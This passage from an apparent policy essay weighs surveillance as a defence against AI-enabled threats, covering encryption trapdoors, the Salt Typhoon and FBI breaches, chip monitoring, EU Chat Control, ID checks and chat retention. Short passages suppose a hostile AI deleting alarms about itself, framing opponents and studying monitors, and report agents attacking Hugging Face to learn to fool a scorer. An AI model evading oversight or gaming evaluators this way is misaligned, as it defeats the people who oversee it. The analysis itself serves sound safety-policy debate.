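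The oversight Kurzweil wanted solves none of these problems. A judge can refuse a police officer a warrant, but cannot stop a thief who already has the key. It is also unclear which countries' judges would have authority. If Britain can demand access to a messaging service, China can too, and somebody would have to decide which governments respect the law enough to be given access.

Neumann and colleagues do not oppose lawful surveillance. They note that an FBI unit warned in 1992 that encryption might make most wiretaps useless within three years, but that the police gained better methods instead. The police may not manage as well in future, since strong encryption is now far more common. Trapdoors in encryption would still be a poor defence against a hostile AI, because it could write its own encryption program without one, and ordinary people would then be easier to spy on than the AI.

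### Break-ins at surveillance systems

American telephone companies must already be able to intercept communications when a court orders it. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, announced that hackers linked to China had broken into several of these companies. According to CISA (2024), the hackers stole customers' call records, accessed the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that police had requested under court orders. ASIS International reports that they also reached systems used for court-ordered tracking. Chinese officials denied the allegations.

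The group, known as Salt Typhoon, was hard to remove. The Record reports that in December 2024 officials thought the hackers probably still had access. A joint advisory announced by CISA (2025) describes related intrusions in several countries, aimed at long-term access.

The case supports the warning that surveillance data attracts spies, but the official statement does not say that the hackers got in through the interception systems. Fortune (2024) reports that officials came to believe the hackers wanted broad access to Americans' information, not just surveillance records. The officials advised telephone companies to use more encryption, among other measures.

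The FBI has since had similar trouble with its own systems. On 17 February 2026 it detected suspicious activity in a system that stores personal data on people under investigation and court-authorised records of their calls and internet activity. *FBI Warns Congress* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the intruders got in through an outside supplier and that several news organisations named China as the suspect. *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network* (Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2026) cites a source who linked the incident to a system for managing wiretaps and foreign intelligence warrants.

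In November 2026 the Associated Press reported another possible breach, this time of the FBI database that police across the country use to find wanted and missing people (*FBI Investigating Apparent Hack of Its Key National Criminal Justice Database*, 2026). President Trump acknowledged the hack two days later, but its extent was still unclear (DiMolfetta, *Trump acknowledges FBI crime database hack as scope remains unclear*, 2026).

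A hostile AI could use access like this to find out whether anyone had noticed it and to delete alarms about its own activity. If everyone wore a freedom tag, it could also watch its opponents and invent evidence to have them arrested. It might not even need to break in, because it could be the AI that interprets the recordings.

According to METR and Redwood, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how to fool an automatic scorer. A surveillance system that decides who looks suspicious does a similar job, so a capable AI would have good reason to study it. Buterin prefers defences that make targets harder to harm, such as air filters, which avoid this danger because they hold no information about anybody.

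### Mutual transparency and private checks

David Brin, an American physicist and science-fiction writer, argued in *The Transparent Society* (1998) that cameras would spread whatever the law said, so people should concentrate on who can see the footage. He imagined two cities with cameras on every street. Only the police can watch in the first, while in the second, which Brin preferred, any citizen can look through any camera, including those inside the police station.

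Schneier objected to Brin's idea in 2008, arguing that sharing information equally does not make people equally powerful. A police officer who learns your secrets can arrest you, but you can't arrest the officer. Brin's idea works best when it applies mainly to officials, for example through public records of how often they use surveillance and why. Opening every camera to everyone would help a hostile AI, which could watch them all at once. The footage could also reveal targets that need to stay hidden, such as Ukraine's small generators.

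Bostrom suggests "structured transparency" to make a surveillance system harder to abuse. Several independent parties would have to agree before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision, with names removed where possible. He thinks this may be technically achievable but leaves open whether it would work in practice. The parties would also need to use different software, because a flaw in shared software could compromise all of them.

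SecureDNA, a non-profit screening service, lets a company that makes DNA check an order against a list of dangerous sequences. The company's computer breaks the order into short pieces and disguises them. Several separate servers then transform the pieces with secret keys so that the system can compare them with a similarly disguised list. Both the service and the company can learn that there is a match without the service seeing the order or the company seeing the list.

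This works because a dangerous virus has known sequences, but a plotter doesn't have to write any particular sentences. The technique also doesn't limit what officials put on the secret list of search targets. They could use it to search for a banned political leaflet, and because the list is secret, users would find it hard to tell.

### Monitoring chips instead of people

Training the most advanced AI takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to monitor than billions of people. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later have to show inspectors a training history that matched the fingerprints.

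Inspectors would need to check only a sample of chips. If a secret training run used 10,000 of 10 million registered chips, or one in 1,000, checking 3,000 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The arithmetic is the same as in Kurzweil's blood-testing scheme, but a false alarm would lead to a company being inspected rather than an innocent person going to prison.

The scheme would miss unregistered chips, and it would do little about people who misuse an existing model, because that takes far fewer chips. Chip monitoring therefore defends against someone building a new superintelligence or running huge numbers of copies, and smaller attackers would require other defences.

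Chip monitoring can also create a new back door. In May 2025 American legislators introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of exported advanced chips and which supporters hoped would stop smuggling to China. That August Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, argued that back doors and kill switches would help hackers, and cited the Clipper Chip as a warning.

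Nvidia's argument is much stronger against remote control than against a location check. No signal travels faster than 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip responds to a trusted server within ten milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of that server, because the signal has to go there and back. The check shows roughly where the chip is, but not what it is computing. It also doesn't give anyone the power to switch the chip off, which Buterin's soft pause would require.

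### Scanning private messages in Europe

The European Union has argued since 2022 about whether software should scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. The dispute shows how hard it is for democracies to agree on automated surveillance, though it is not about AI attacks. Critics named the original proposal "Chat Control". Mondaq's *Chat Control* explains that the proposal let a court or other independent authority order a service to scan its users' messages, even encrypted ones.

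By December 2026, EU negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted messages from Chat Control, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Only the sender and recipient can read such messages. The negotiators still disagreed about other private messages. In the main dispute, described by Meister (2026) in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, the Council, which represents the member governments, wants to let companies choose whether to scan all users' messages. The European Parliament wants to make scanning compulsory, but only for suspects.

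Companies can already scan unencrypted messages voluntarily. Their legal permission lapsed in April 2026, after Parliament refused by a single vote to extend it, but a new interim regulation in July restored it until April 2028. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that talks in late September produced no agreement on private chats. heise online's *Chat scanning* describes a leaked proposal of 27 November that would make voluntary scanning permanent and add orders aimed at particular users or parts of a service. Critics said this would combine two kinds of surveillance instead of choosing between them. The next negotiating session was due on 8 December.

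More than 600 scientists urged the EU to limit detection to suspects identified by a judicial authority, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control*. They argued that software that recognises known images is easy for criminals to evade and can lead to false accusations. They thought nobody could get error rates below a few per cent in a reliable system for detecting new images or attempts to groom children. Even with a 1% error rate, a service that scanned 100 million innocent messages a day would wrongly flag a million of them.

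The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images, disagrees. Its technology chief has called similar technical objections "misconceptions", and its head of policy told TechRadar that limiting detection to individual suspects would be a mistake because the problem is so large. The charity has a point, since the police cannot get a warrant for an abuser nobody suspects yet. This is the dilemma Kurzweil described, but the false alarms are a serious drawback of scanning everyone to resolve it.

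### Identity checks for powerful models

In April 2025 OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations that wanted to use some of its most advanced models in their own software. Someone from each organisation had to provide a government identity document. OpenAI said a small minority of developers deliberately broke its rules. Without such checks, a person OpenAI bans can return under another name, and investigators may be unable to trace an attack.

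The checks exclude people who lack an accepted document, and they create another store of data that could be stolen. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord said a breach at an outside supplier might have exposed identity photographs of about 70,000 users. Restrictions can also hinder honest security researchers, some of whom complained that OpenAI's Daybreak programme did so.

The zero-knowledge proofs that Buterin favours could let a company keep out people it had banned without learning anyone's name. But if the police needed to trace an attacker, someone would have to hold a key linking accounts to names, which would be another trapdoor. Identity checks are easiest to justify for tools that can do serious damage, such as models trained to break into computers, and much harder to justify for ordinary conversations.

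### Keeping conversations with AI

A copyright case led to a major dispute in 2025 about storing AI conversations. The *New York Times* and other publishers were suing OpenAI and feared that deleted chats might contain evidence. In May a federal court ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI, which normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, objected that the order violated its users' privacy. Its duty to keep new conversations ended in September. The court later ordered it to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that order in January 2026.

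Safety teams have a different reason to keep conversations. Someone planning an attack might spread harmless-looking questions over several months, and only someone who had them all could see the pattern. Anthropic keeps conversations for up to two years if they break its rules. If it kept every conversation that long, a thief could steal about 24 times as much as under a 30-day limit. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, legal troubles and marriages, so the stolen records could do serious harm.

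Companies must also decide when to tell the police. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, OpenAI said it had banned the attacker's account the previous June over violent content but had not alerted the police because it had seen no credible and imminent plan. Canadian ministers demanded an explanation, and OpenAI loosened its rule for contacting the police. With a looser rule, the police may catch more attackers, but companies will also report more innocent people. If a service with 800 million weekly users wrongly reports one in 100,000 of them, the police will receive 8,000 false reports every week.

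Records of what AI agents do raise fewer problems than records of what people say. OpenAI needed records of agent activity to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face. But an agent that manages someone's email will handle private messages, so where possible its operator should record which commands it ran and which computers it contacted without storing the messages.
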